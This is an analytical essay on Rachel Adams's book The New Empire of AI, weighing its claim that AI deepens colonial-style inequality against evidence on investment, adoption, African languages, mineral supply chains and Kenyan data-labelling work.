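# Rachel Adams's The New Empire of AI and its argument on global inequality

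## The book, its thesis and its reviews

*The New Empire of AI* (2024), by Rachel Adams, is about which countries gain from artificial intelligence (AI) and which lose. Adams argues that AI, as companies and governments now build and sell it, extends colonial patterns of extraction, in which minerals, labour and data leave one place while most of the value goes to another. She expects this to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. She uses the term "majority world" for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere in which most people live, roughly the same countries that diplomats usually call the Global South.

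Adams came to the subject from outside computing. She holds degrees in English literature, international human rights law and philosophy, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Rachel Adams*. Her doctorate dealt with transparency and surveillance, as she discussed on Conflict Tipping's podcast *The New Empire of AI with Dr Rachel Adams* (2024). By 2022 she was a principal researcher at a policy institute and was giving conference talks on colonialism and AI, such as *Decolonising AI* (2022), posted by Research ICT Africa. She later founded the Africa-based Global Center on AI Governance. There she leads the African Observatory on Responsible AI and the Global Index on Responsible AI, according to the University of Cape Town's profile *Dr Rachel Adams*. She helps to write AI policy as well as criticising the industry. According to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*, she co-led the drafting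 of the African Union's AI strategy and is Research Professor and Executive Director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

Polity released the e-book on 5 November 2024 and the British hardback on 22 November. The American hardback was due in January 2025, and a paperback in April 2026. The book has a prologue, an introduction called "The AI Divide", seven chapters and a coda. The AI divide is the gap between countries that build and profit from AI and countries that do not. Adams says her first chapter frames the book by examining AI's part in a new world order, and her second covers the economics of the divide.

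The first chapter begins in January 2016 at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Switzerland, where the Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, announced a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" with AI at its centre. Cyril Ramaphosa, then South Africa's deputy president, attended, and after he became president in 2018 he called for nominations to a commission that would plan the country's response. Adams recalls a boardroom meeting some months after Davos at which a chief executive asked a group of social scientists what AI and the Fourth Industrial Revolution were. To many in the room, AI seemed remote from the country's immediate concerns of food security, decent housing and violence against women. She treats South Africa's story as typical of the majority world, where governments took up a policy agenda that had started elsewhere.

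### The argument in five premises

The thesis consists of five claims. Adams makes some of them in the first chapter and one at the book's launch in Cape Town. The rest come from the publisher's summary.

1. European colonial empires produced a deeply unequal world, and did so on purpose. Adams made this point at the launch, as its host reported in EthicsLab's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025).
2. AI rests on that inequality. The publisher's phrase is "an unequal global system of power".
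3. The present incentives deepen the inequality. Profit drives the development of AI, Adams writes in the first chapter, and countries that cannot keep pace fall behind.
4. Rich countries will suffer too. The publisher's summary lists more migration, political instability and populism, and climate-related disasters.
5. AI can therefore keep its promise of a better world only if its present course stops, the incentives change, and its production and use move away from the wealthy countries.

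The argument depends mainly on the third premise, because premises 1 and 2 describe a starting point, and a world that starts out unequal can become less so. Adams supports the third premise by claiming that talk of AI's promise to all humanity hid the interests of the companies that guided its development, among which she names Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Alibaba. In *AI Is Bad News for the Global South*, published a month after the book, Adams (2024) adds that firms design AI largely around English and wealthy customers, so it fits poorly elsewhere. But a company seeking profit has a reason to sell to poor countries as well as a reason to neglect them, so the profit motive alone does not determine whether the gap will widen or narrow.

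The one statistic in the chapter's opening pages is weak evidence for the thesis. Adams reports that South Africa's Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), has risen since the 2018 commission. She concludes that AI has so far failed to bring the promised inclusive growth. A rise does show that growth was not inclusive, but it does not show that AI contributed, because the pandemic fell in the same years and a commission that plans for AI does not mean that the economy already runs on it. The coefficient also measures inequality within one country, while the thesis mainly concerns inequality between countries.

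Adams makes two different complaints. The first is that AI excludes the majority world, where it arrives late, works badly or does not arrive at all. The second is that the industry exploits poorer countries, taking what it needs from them and paying little for it. The publisher's summary likewise mentions both people whom AI subjugates and people who miss its benefits. The colonial comparison suits exploitation much better than exclusion, because empires drew their subjects in. An excluded country may need more of the technology, while an exploited one needs better terms or protection.

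The fifth premise is the strongest, because its "only if" makes decentralisation a necessary condition. A reader could accept the earlier premises and still prefer another remedy, such as cheap access to foreign systems. The premise's wording also varies; the summary on the publisher's page has "decentralized and decoupled from wealthier nations", but the e-book listing leaves out "decoupled". Decoupling would mean that poorer countries stop relying on suppliers in rich ones, whereas decentralising could just mean that more places have developers and data centres. In an interview a year later, presented by UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism*, Adams spoke of treating AI infrastructure as a global commons, which is closer to sharing it than to decoupling.

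### What is old and what is new in this empire

Adams uses "empire" to mean a system of unequal power in which states and companies together draw resources, labour and data from other peoples, and no longer need to hold territory to do so. EthicsLab, a research group at the University of Cape Town, describes in detail how she distinguishes the old empire from the new.

The first continuity is extraction. AI systems need minerals, data and human labour, and the infrastructure that these inputs sustain may deepen the economic dependency of the places that supply them. A second is classification. Colonial administrations governed by sorting people into bureaucratic and racial categories, and EthicsLab likens this to algorithms that sort populations today and so reinforce economic and social hierarchies. A third is the partnership between government and private capital. The familiar historical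 example is the British East India Company, which ruled much of India until the Crown took over in 1858. For a modern parallel, EthicsLab cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who has suggested that states go easy on large technology companies because they see these companies as possible deputies for state power. EthicsLab's account mixes such references with Adams's argument, so some of the detail may be the group's own interpretation.

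What is new about this empire is that it rules at a distance, through data, computing power and digital infrastructure rather than soldiers and governors. Its divisions depend on who owns or has access to these resources. EthicsLab also calls it intimate, because it reaches into how individuals make decisions and experience emotions.

The geography of empire has changed as well. In the first chapter Adams describes an arms race for leadership in AI with China at its centre, and EthicsLab reports that she places warnings about AI as a threat to humankind within the power struggle between China and the United States. Empires have long been rivals, but neither country was among the European powers whose deliberate making of inequality forms her first premise, and China itself suffered foreign encroachment in the nineteenth century. Any continuity must therefore lie in the pattern of relations,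 since the rulers are different.

### Earlier writing on data colonialism, and Karen Hao's book

Scholars had been developing an account of that pattern for several years before Adams's book. Jim Thatcher and colleagues wrote about "data colonialism" in 2016. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias took up the idea in 2019, arguing that turning human relations into data, and the data into a commodity, recreates a colonising form of power. That year, Paola Ricaurte also wrote about the ways of thinking that data-centred systems impose, and Abeba Birhane published an essay on the algorithmic colonisation of Africa.

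Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) brought this literature to AI researchers in *Decolonial AI*. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, which Alphabet owns. They distinguish colonialism from coloniality. Historical colonialism meant appropriating territory, exploiting nature and labour, and directly controlling social structures. Coloniality is what survives after the colonisers have left, in the economy, in political authority, and in ideas about gender and whose knowledge counts. Their term "algorithmic coloniality" covers how algorithms affect resource allocation, political behaviour and existing discrimination. The remedies they propose, such as a more self-critical technical practice and a readiness to learn from those on the margins, are mostly for people who build AI.

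Adams (2021) joined the discussion from South Africa with *Can artificial intelligence be decolonized?*, an article in *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews*. Its main criticisms were that AI ethics, the field that was supposed to correct the industry, itself relies on colonial reasoning, and that AI divides people along racial lines. The book keeps the historical frame but moves towards political economy. In the first chapter, she writes that global inequality is a matter of how goods, resources and benefits are distributed and who has power over global decisions. That makes the claim easier to test, because economists can measure income distribution far more readily than a colonial habit of thought.

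About six months after Adams's book, the journalist Karen Hao published one with a very similar title. *Empire of AI* (2025) is a reported history of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and of the wider damage Hao attributes to the industry. It grew out of "AI Colonialism", her series for *MIT Technology Review*, as she explained in C-VILLE's *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*. The two authors share much of their vocabulary but differ over what the empire is. Hao said on the podcast Killswitch, in *boomers, doomers, and the new empire*, that people should think of companies like OpenAI as new forms of empire. Adams sees an empire as a partnership between a company and a state. OpenAI, which is central to Hao's story, is not among the six companies Adams names in her opening pages.

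Polity has since published a third book on this theme, Nick Srnicek's *Silicon Empires*. The description in Progressive Geographies' *Nick Srnicek, Silicon Empires* (2026) stresses tensions between corporate ambitions and national interests. If those tensions are serious, the partnership of state and company in Adams's definition is less stable than the word "empire" suggests.

### Reviews and endorsements

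Adams's book has received few independent critical reviews. Much of the praise for it consists of endorsements on the publisher's page. The novelist Chen Qiufan, co-author of *AI 2041*, calls the book "incisive and alarming". Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria says it captures AI's effect on people outside the West. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, recommends it to anyone who wants to understand what AI means for the Global South. All three know the field, and Adams had cited Marivate's research on South African languages in her 2021 article. However, publishers print endorsements to sell books, and none of these three criticises anything in Adams's.

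*The Parliament Magazine*, which covers European Union politics, reviewed the book. In the sentence Polity quotes, the reviewer calls AI "a new empire in the making" and warns that poorer societies could become stuck in exploitation and poverty. The sentence restates the book's thesis without judging the evidence. A short reader's note on a personal website, amorehead's *The New Empire of AI*, is cooler in tone. Its writer takes from the book that rich countries may have a first mover's advantage in the near term, but that the long-term outcome still depends on what the global AI community does.

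EthicsLab's account of the launch is longer and more thoughtful than any of these, but it is not a review. EthicsLab hosted the event in March 2025 with the university's AI Initiative and vice-chancellor to celebrate the book, and Adams is an honorary research associate of the group. The account is therefore useful for learning what she argues, but it carries little weight as a judgement of whether she is right.

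Hao's book has drawn more debate, some of it relevant to Adams. Newfield (2025), in *How Do We Escape Today's AI?*, admired Hao's reporting and observed that she means the word "empire" literally. Dessewffy, in *Too early to tell*, shared Hao's concern about the current course of AI but objected that the technology's future form is "anything but certain". This objection would apply only partly to Adams, because her fifth premise assumes that the course can change. It would apply more strongly to her third premise, which forecasts where present incentives lead.

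### Does the colonial comparison hold?

Colonial powers took land by force and ruled the people who lived on it, whereas most people who use AI choose to. A firm in Nairobi that pays for an American model signs a contract and can cancel it, and South Africa's elected government initiated the country's commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The definition of historical colonialism that Mohamed and colleagues use includes exploiting nature and labour, which AI may do, and appropriating territory, which AI does only in a figurative sense. Adams does not claim otherwise, and she calls this empire new because it rules without conquest.

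Some decolonial writers object to figurative uses of their vocabulary. In their 2012 essay "Decolonization is not a metaphor", Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue that decolonisation means giving land and life back to Indigenous peoples, and that other uses of the word let people feel they have decolonised something without returning any land. Adams cited the essay in *Can artificial intelligence be decolonized?*

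Intention is a further difficulty. Adams says that colonial inequality was deliberate, but AI can deepen inequality without anyone wanting it to. Mohamed and colleagues describe an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which relied on how much each patient's care had cost in the past. As a result, African-American patients missed out at a higher rate than white patients, although the tool was meant to find the people who needed help. They quote the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who says that the intention to deepen racial inequity was more explicit in an earlier era, and that inequity persists today because designers do not think carefully about racism. This weakens the parallel with empire as a project, though it does not reduce the harm.

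The best reply to the objection about conquest comes from dependency theory, which ties the present poverty of some countries to their colonial history and to the unequal economic relations that outlasted it. The theory distinguishes a metropole, the centre of power, from a periphery that has less control over its own affairs. Applied to AI, the argument would be that colonial rule left many economies exporting raw materials and importing finished goods, and that this trade continued after independence. When a new technology arrives, the metropole already has the capital and the skilled people, so the periphery buys from it, and the payments help to fund the next generation of the technology in the metropole. Each purchase is voluntary, but it narrows later choices by making a local alternative harder to build. Adams's South African story fits this reasonably well, since she describes a country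 under pressure to catch up with the world even though nobody forced Ramaphosa to act.

This reply preserves the comparison but weakens it, because any country can become dependent without being conquered. When the companies and ministries of a former colonial power rent American AI, the word "colonial" explains nothing about their dependency. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn that the division into metropole and periphery can reduce real experience to crude pairs such as "West and the rest". China does not fit that pair well, since it lies outside the West but is one of the two rivals in Adams's account.

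The comparison with empire therefore needs evidence about the terms countries get and the alternatives they have. A government that can switch suppliers at a tolerable price, or run a model on its own machines, is a customer, even if it buys from abroad. The imperial reading is much more plausible where switching is ruinously expensive and most of the value of a country's minerals, labour or data ends up elsewhere.

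## How AI's gains concentrate in rich countries

Adams begins with her home country, South Africa. She claims that its Gini coefficient has risen since the presidential commission of 2018, but the official figures do not support this.

### Inequality in South Africa since 2015

South Africa's statistics office, Stats SA, measures inequality with large household surveys in which families keep diaries of what they buy. According to its *Poverty Trends in South Africa*, the Gini coefficient for income fell from 0.656 in 2015 to 0.635 in 2023, the lowest value since the series began at 0.720 in 2006. The Gini coefficient for household spending fell further, from 0.596 to 0.541.

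These figures don't show what happened after 2018, because Stats SA ran no such survey between 2015 and 2023. Inequality could have dropped until 2018 and then climbed part of the way back. But the gap is also a problem for Adams, because when she wrote, no official survey of this kind had been published for the years since the commission. In October 2024, a month before her book came out, the World Bank's *South Africa Poverty and Equity Brief* (2024) still listed the 2014–15 survey as the latest, and Stats SA did not release the first results of the new one until January 2025.

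The impression of a rise may have come from comparing figures from two World Bank publications. The *Poverty & Equity Brief* (2023) lists a Gini of 63.0 for 2014, on a scale of 0 to 100, and *Inequality in Southern Africa* gives 67 for 2018. But the second publication also gives 68 for 2008, so it too shows a slight fall. Neither publication has figures after 2018.

Some evidence supports Adams. The World Bank reported in 2022 that wage inequality in South Africa was increasing, but the income that Stats SA measures also includes social grants. The difference matters because the Bank estimates that inequality there would be about 20 Gini points higher without social transfers and social spending. So earnings may have become more unequal while grants, including one the government introduced during the pandemic, narrowed the gap in household income.

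Even a clear rise in South Africa's Gini would be hard to attribute to AI. Stats SA's fieldwork began in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ended a year later. The World Bank attributes about 41% of South African inequality in 2018 to race, 30% to education and 16% to people's position in the labour market. During the pandemic, low-wage workers suffered almost four times more job losses than high-wage ones. An effect of AI in either direction would be very difficult to find among factors this large. The Gini is best left out of the argument, because a household survey that does not ask who uses AI at work could not isolate that effect.

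### Capital, computing power and electricity

Adams's argument about inequality between countries starts from the fact that building AI takes a great deal of capital and computing power, which only a few countries have. Firms in those countries adopt AI first, become more productive and can then afford to invest more. Countries that lack reliable internet, investment or suitable models adopt AI late, when the leading countries have already moved further ahead.

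The evidence for the first step is very strong. *AI risks making global inequality worse* (Kraus, 2025), a newsletter from the anti-poverty campaign ONE, reports that more than 80% of private AI investment in 2024 went to the G7 countries and another 6% to China. Africa's 54 countries together received 0.05%, about a sixtieth of their roughly 3% share of world output. Investors funded more than 2,000 new AI companies that year, and nine of them were African: four in South Africa, two in Egypt and one each in Cameroon, Nigeria and Tunisia. These figures cover only private money, so they probably understate investment in China, where the state is a large investor.

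The cost of competing at the frontier keeps rising. *An Open Door*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an estimate that the cost of the most advanced models has multiplied by two to three each year for nine years. Even doubling every year means a roughly 500-fold increase. CSIS adds that Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft each have a market value roughly equal to Africa's GDP.

Electricity is a more basic obstacle. According to Kraus, 605 million Africans, or 44%, have no access to it, and the average Nigerian uses less energy in a year than an air conditioner in the United States. The world's data centres consumed 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to CSIS, while all households in sub-Saharan Africa may use between 430 and 500 in 2030. A government facing that shortage has good reasons to supply homes and clinics before a data centre.

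A country can gain from AI without building it. Most rich countries do not train frontier models, and their firms buy access from abroad. Investment figures show where the industry's profits will probably go, but AI's effect on everyone else's productivity depends on who uses it and for what.

### What the PwC and McKinsey forecasts imply

In a December 2024 article in *Foreign Policy*, Adams relies on a forecast by the consulting firm PwC for the size of AI's gains. PwC predicted in 2017 that AI would contribute $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with 84% of it going to China, North America and Europe and 8% to a group it called "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets".

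Large economies would receive most of any gain even if AI raised every country's output by the same percentage, so those shares alone do not show a widening gap. The gap widens only if the leading regions' share of the gain is larger than their share of world output. In the table below, the output shares are rounded estimates for 2017 at market exchange rates, and the shares of the gain add up to 101% because of rounding.

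| Region | Share of the gain | Gain in trillions of dollars | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, North America and Europe | 84% | 13.2 | about 65% |
| Developed Asia | 6% | 0.9 | about 10% |
| Latin America | 3% | 0.5 | about 7% |
| Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets | 8% | 1.3 | about 17% |

On these numbers the gap widens, but by less than the split of 84% to 8% implies. PwC expected AI to make the world economy about 14% larger. If world output is 100, the last group starts with 17 and gains 8% of the extra 14, or about 1.1, so it grows by less than 7%. The first group starts with 65 and gains 84% of the extra 14, or almost 12, so it grows by 18%. The last group's share of world output falls from 17% to about 16%. Faster growth from other causes, such as India's, could easily outweigh a loss of that size.

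China fits badly into a division between North and South. PwC forecast that China would gain $7 trillion, more than North America and Europe combined. China's income per head was still below the world average in 2017, so the largest gain in the forecast goes to a middle-income country that is catching up with the United States. Developed Asia, which includes Japan and South Korea, is rich but gets less than its proportional share. The forecast fits Adams's picture of two rival powers pulling away from everyone else much better than it fits a division between former colonisers and former colonies. It gives no separate figure for Africa, because PwC grouped the continent with Australia and much of Asia.

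The forecast is also old. PwC made it five years before ChatGPT, and people still repeat it, though repetition adds no evidence for it. CSIS uses the same regional percentages alongside a newer worldwide total from another firm, and Global Issues' *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (2025) quotes the $15.7 trillion figure.

Adams also cites a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI, which produces text and images, could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. McKinsey expected the largest gains in high technology, banking and retail, and the smallest in agriculture. Farming employs between 42% and 48% of Africa's workforce, according to CSIS, so if McKinsey is right, the continent would gain less even with perfect internet access. But Adams points out that McKinsey made its estimate early, when little was known about AI on farms in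 poorer countries. She describes an app from Tanzania's Sokoine University of Agriculture that advises farmers on crop diseases, yields and local markets, though she considers such projects still too small to show whether AI will transform African economies.

### Who uses AI

Forecasts matter less now that there are figures on actual use. Microsoft estimates the share of people in the Global North (the richer countries) and the Global South who have used a generative AI product in a given period. The first two rows below come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), and the last comes from *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*.

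| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* concluded that adoption had grown nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South. That is true in percentage points, with a rise of 1.8 in the North and 1.0 in the South. Relative to where each group started, growth was almost the same, at 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South. In early 2026, use grew by about 11% in the North and 9% in the South, so the gap widened both in percentage points and in relative terms.

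Adams's prediction has therefore held so far, but the evidence is limited to three readings over about a year. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The gap in percentage points nearly always grows while the leaders are in the fast phase, and it can shrink later, as it did with mobile phones. Just over a quarter of the North uses AI, so it is too early to tell whether the South's lag is temporary or permanent.

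Microsoft estimates AI use from data its own products send back, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. These estimates are probably least reliable where most people go online with a cheap phone. Microsoft also counts someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as a programmer who works with AI all day, though only the programmer's kind of use does much for productivity.

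Part of the gap between rich and poor countries predates AI, because people without internet access also missed the gains of earlier digital technologies. Adams reports that only 25% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, and that African women are an estimated 32% less likely than men to use mobile internet. According to Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption rises quickly but benefits remain unequal*, nearly half of humanity lacks the basics needed to use AI tools. AI makes being offline a greater disadvantage, but the remedy is mostly to build cables, masts and power stations.

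### African languages

An internet connection is of limited use for AI if the model handles the user's language badly. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Much of that collection is in English and covers every kind of document, while a language with millions of speakers but few websites may contribute little beyond news and religious texts. The model then has few examples of each word to learn from and picks up little of what the language's speakers know.

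The same question can also cost more and take longer to answer in isiZulu than in English. Before a model processes text, software cuts it into fragments, and developers choose the fragments most common in their training data. A common English word is often a single fragment, whereas a long isiZulu word may break into several. More fragments take longer to process, and companies usually charge by the fragment. Adams adds that developers in the Global South must put in at least twice the effort to make their applications work, often through long trial and error and retraining a model on local data.

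Speech is another difficulty, and it matters for people who read little or have only a basic phone. *South African Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes voice systems that handle South African speech poorly. The article also covers MzansiLM, a publicly available language model that the University of Cape Town's computer science department introduced in June 2026 as a local answer to the problem.

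The large commercial models can now hold a conversation in widely spoken African languages such as Swahili and Hausa. Better language support brings in users, and Microsoft links rising use in Japan to stronger multilingual abilities. But models can learn Japanese from an immense written record, which most of Africa's more than 2,000 languages lack. In October 2026, *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) still called the absence of African languages from large models a major concern for the continent's policymakers and technology leaders. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) made a similar point the same month in reporting on an initiative in Togo. The models of 2025 and 2026 have probably narrowed the gap for the biggest languages and done much less for the rest.

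Some critics see problems beyond vocabulary. Garner (2025), writing from Rwanda in *Leapfrogging literacy?*, argues that people who let a model write for them give up part of their thinking to a written history dominated by white men. In a small experiment described in *African cultures and languages deserve to be digitised*, Chukura (2026) asked the paid version of Claude, Anthropic's model, for the history of her people, the Shilluk of South Sudan, and got a few short, simplified paragraphs. The answer included a caveat that much of the early history rests on oral tradition and colonial-era anthropology, each with its own biases.

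One conversation proves little, and a careful historian would give the same warning about the sources. But it does show that language and worldview are separate problems. Chukura asked about a history that few people have written down, and a model fluent in Shilluk would have had the same thin and partly colonial record to draw on. More training text in African languages will help with the language problem, but addressing the worldview problem also requires someone to record what elders know before they die, as Chukura recommends.

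### Open-weight models and cheap phones

The most serious objection to Adams's account is that poorer countries can skip stages, as many African countries did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landline networks. Africa Is a Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026) treats this "leapfrogging" and extraction as rival accounts of the continent's prospects. The economists Martin Schindler, Nikola Spatafora and Andrew Tiffin are hopeful in allAfrica's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026), citing examples such as a Kenyan farmer who gets planting advice on a basic phone and a Nigerian teacher who uses a chatbot to help pupils catch up in mathematics.

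Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make the objection much stronger, because adapting a finished model costs far less than training a large one. A team in Accra can take a free model and train it further on local crops or a local language without paying for the initial training, which is the largest cost. CSIS also points to small models, which by one estimate use less than a fifth of the energy of a large one. Open models trail the best closed ones by about 15 months, according to the studies that CSIS cites, but a service that identifies crop diseases has little need for the best model available.

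The best-known example supporting this objection is R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged R1 nearly equal to OpenAI's ChatGPT and cited its reported development cost of $5.6 million, compared with $100 million for the older GPT-4. It also noted that many experts doubted the figure. Their doubts were reasonable, because the $5.6 million covered only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek built R1, not earlier experiments, salaries or chip purchases.

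Adams answered the objection a few weeks later, during the AI summit in Paris. She told France 24 that AI remains extremely expensive to produce and that DeepSeek too had millions to spend, whereas African innovators are much further behind in the finance they need for cutting-edge systems. She is right, and the full cost of R1 strengthens her point. But the objection is mainly about who can use a frontier model rather than who can build one, and a firm that downloads R1 pays none of its training costs.

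She does not regard poorer countries as helpless. In the same interview, she praised African developers working on food insecurity, textbooks in local languages and apps for pregnant women. In *Constraint to Capability*, Rosén and Adams (2025) set out to "flip" the usual narrative about AI in the Global South. If local developers can do so much with modest funds, lagging behind the AI frontier may harm their countries less than the third premise of her book implies.

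DeepSeek has spread furthest where Western companies are weak. Microsoft's estimates, summarised by Global Advisors (2026), put its market share at 16% to 20% in Ethiopia, Tunisia, Malawi, Zimbabwe and Madagascar, and show little use in North America and Europe. Most of these users presumably use DeepSeek's free chatbot rather than run the model themselves, so they are customers of a Chinese company when they might otherwise have been customers of an American one.

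Running a model independently still takes chips, steady electricity and skilled staff, which the investment figures show to be scarce. The Kenyan farmer needs only a basic phone, but someone has to run the computer that answers. A company in Malawi pays DeepSeek nothing to adapt its open model, but will probably rent the computing power from a data centre abroad.

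## What AI takes from poorer countries

Low investment and slow adoption are signs that poorer countries are excluded from AI. Adams also accuses the AI industry of exploiting these countries by taking from them on unfair terms. On the Conflict Tipping podcast, she discussed how producing AI harms people, from those who label data to those who deal with electronic waste.

### Cobalt and other minerals

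Critics mention cobalt more than any other mineral. It stabilises many lithium-ion batteries, and about three quarters of the world's mined supply comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Feeding the Machine*, companies there are accused of subjecting "artisanal" miners, who dig by hand, to a form of modern slavery.

Most Congolese cobalt comes from large industrial mines, many of them Chinese-owned, which extract it along with copper and turn it into a powder called cobalt hydroxide. Traders also buy ore from artisanal miners and sell it into the same supply chain, so later buyers can rarely tell who mined it. Refiners in China turn most of the powder into battery chemicals. A little of the metal ends up in data centres, in the backup batteries that keep servers running until generators start, in the magnetic coating of hard disks and in the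 wiring of some chips. Congo's government collects royalties and taxes, and its state mining company owns minority stakes in several large mines. Refiners, battery makers and carmakers earn most of the value added later.

Batteries account for roughly three quarters of cobalt demand, and electric cars alone for more than two fifths. Much of the rest goes into heat-resistant alloys for jet engines and into industrial tools and catalysts. Market statistics do not usually list AI separately, but a rough estimate is possible. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts and has ten minutes of backup needs about 17 megawatt-hours of batteries, as much as 280 electric cars with 60-kilowatt-hour packs. If the world built 200 such data centres a year, their backup batteries would equal those of about 57,000 cars, or about a third of one per cent of the more than 17 million electric cars sold annually.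 Many data centres use a type of lithium battery that contains no cobalt.

The abuses in Congolese cobalt mining are real, but they mainly reflect demand for cars and phones rather than AI. Tantalum would make a better example. Manufacturers use it in capacitors, small parts that steady the voltage on circuit boards, including those in AI servers, and Congo is one of the largest producers. In 2024 the M23 rebel group captured Rubaya, one of the world's biggest sources of tantalum ore, and United Nations experts reported that it was taxing the trade. Other electronics also use tantalum, though, so AI accounts for only part of the demand.

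Congo also has more power over the terms of sale than the word "extraction" implies. In February 2025 its government suspended cobalt exports, which a colony could not have done, and that October it replaced the ban with quotas. The price more than doubled within the year. But foreign interest in the country's minerals is growing. In May 2026, Harrison Stetler described in Africa Is Country's *AI* section how American mining firms, financiers and technology investors were pushing into Congo with the Trump administration's support, which he considers a revival of imperial logic. Rivalry between American and Chinese buyers could still get Congo a better price, provided its government bargains for the public rather than for a few officials.

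### Electricity for African data centres

Electricity is the weakest part of the argument that AI extracts resources from poorer countries. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, so companies train and run nearly all large models on other continents' power. The problem for Africans has been too little electricity to run AI themselves.

This could change if large data centres arrive before the power stations needed to supply them. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. It was to start at 100 megawatts and might later reach one gigawatt, in a country where peak demand on the grid is a little over two gigawatts. Backers of Africa's new "AI factories" promote them as a route to digital sovereignty, but Awonusi Ayomide Jesudamilare warned in Africa Is a Country in July 2026 that their electricity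 deals may create isolated private power supplies within public systems.

Such an island can form when a data centre signs a long contract for a power station's output or builds its own station. It then has reliable electricity while homes nearby still have blackouts, and the public utility loses a customer that could have helped to pay for the grid. But a large customer with a long contract can persuade banks to finance a power station that nobody would otherwise build. If the station sells its surplus to the grid, households gain. The outcome depends on the contract, especially who pays for new transmission lines and who is left with the debt if the customer leaves.

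### What data workers do

The best evidence for Adams's charge concerns labour. Data workers prepare the examples an AI model learns from and check its output. For a self-driving car, they tag everything in dashcam footage so that the car does not brake for a passing cloud, as Earthbound Report (2026) explains in a review of another book. For a chatbot, they may compare two answers and mark the better one.

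Some workers in poorer countries help build safety filters for chatbots. They read the worst material so that users don't have to, and label each passage according to whether it describes, say, sexual abuse or violence. Developers then train a second, smaller model on thousands of labelled passages until it can recognise similar text, and use it to screen what the chatbot writes.

The work can do lasting psychological damage. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for a labelling company. He then did a second job, writing messages to lonely people on behalf of sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, and at one of its events a speaker compared the members' position to life under the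 Imperial British East Africa Company.

Nobody has a good count of these workers. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* attributes an estimate of 150 to 430 million "data laborers" to the World Bank. But according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the Bank's estimate of 154 to 435 million covers all online gig workers, including translators and web designers, so the number of people who train AI must be much smaller.

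### Sama in Nairobi

The best-documented African employer is Sama, an American outsourcing company with offices in Nairobi. OpenAI hired it in November 2021 to label toxic text for the safety filter behind ChatGPT. According to CBS News, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker, and workers said they earned between $1.50 and $2 an hour before tax. That is 12% to 16% of the price. Sama also had to pay for supervisors, quality checks and offices out of the remainder.

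The contracts were small, worth about $200,000 in total according to documents obtained by *TIME* and cited in Condia's *Kenyan content moderators behind ChatGPT ask Parliament to probe Open AI*. At $12.50 an hour, that buys 16,000 hours of work, or about eight people working for a year. Some of the workers later petitioned Kenya's parliament, reporting post-traumatic stress and low pay. OpenAI acknowledged that the work had been "challenging", according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*.

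The lawsuits against Sama concern its other business at the time, moderating posts for Facebook. Moderation differs somewhat from training AI, but Sama also did it for an American client, and the workers saw similar material. Daniel Motaung came from South Africa in 2019 to take the job. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, his lawyers say the advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and did not mention disturbing content. Doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. Sama dismissed him soon after he tried to form a union, though the company says it was for bullying colleagues.

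Motaung sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting. Sama denies the allegations. Meta argues that it never employed him and that Kenyan courts have no authority over a company not registered in Kenya. His lawyers answer that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because Sama's staff worked inside Facebook's systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time.

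A group of 185 moderators brought another case after losing their jobs in 2023. They want $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. They say Majorel, the firm that took over the Facebook work, blacklisted them. Settlement talks with Meta collapsed in October 2023, according to Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*.

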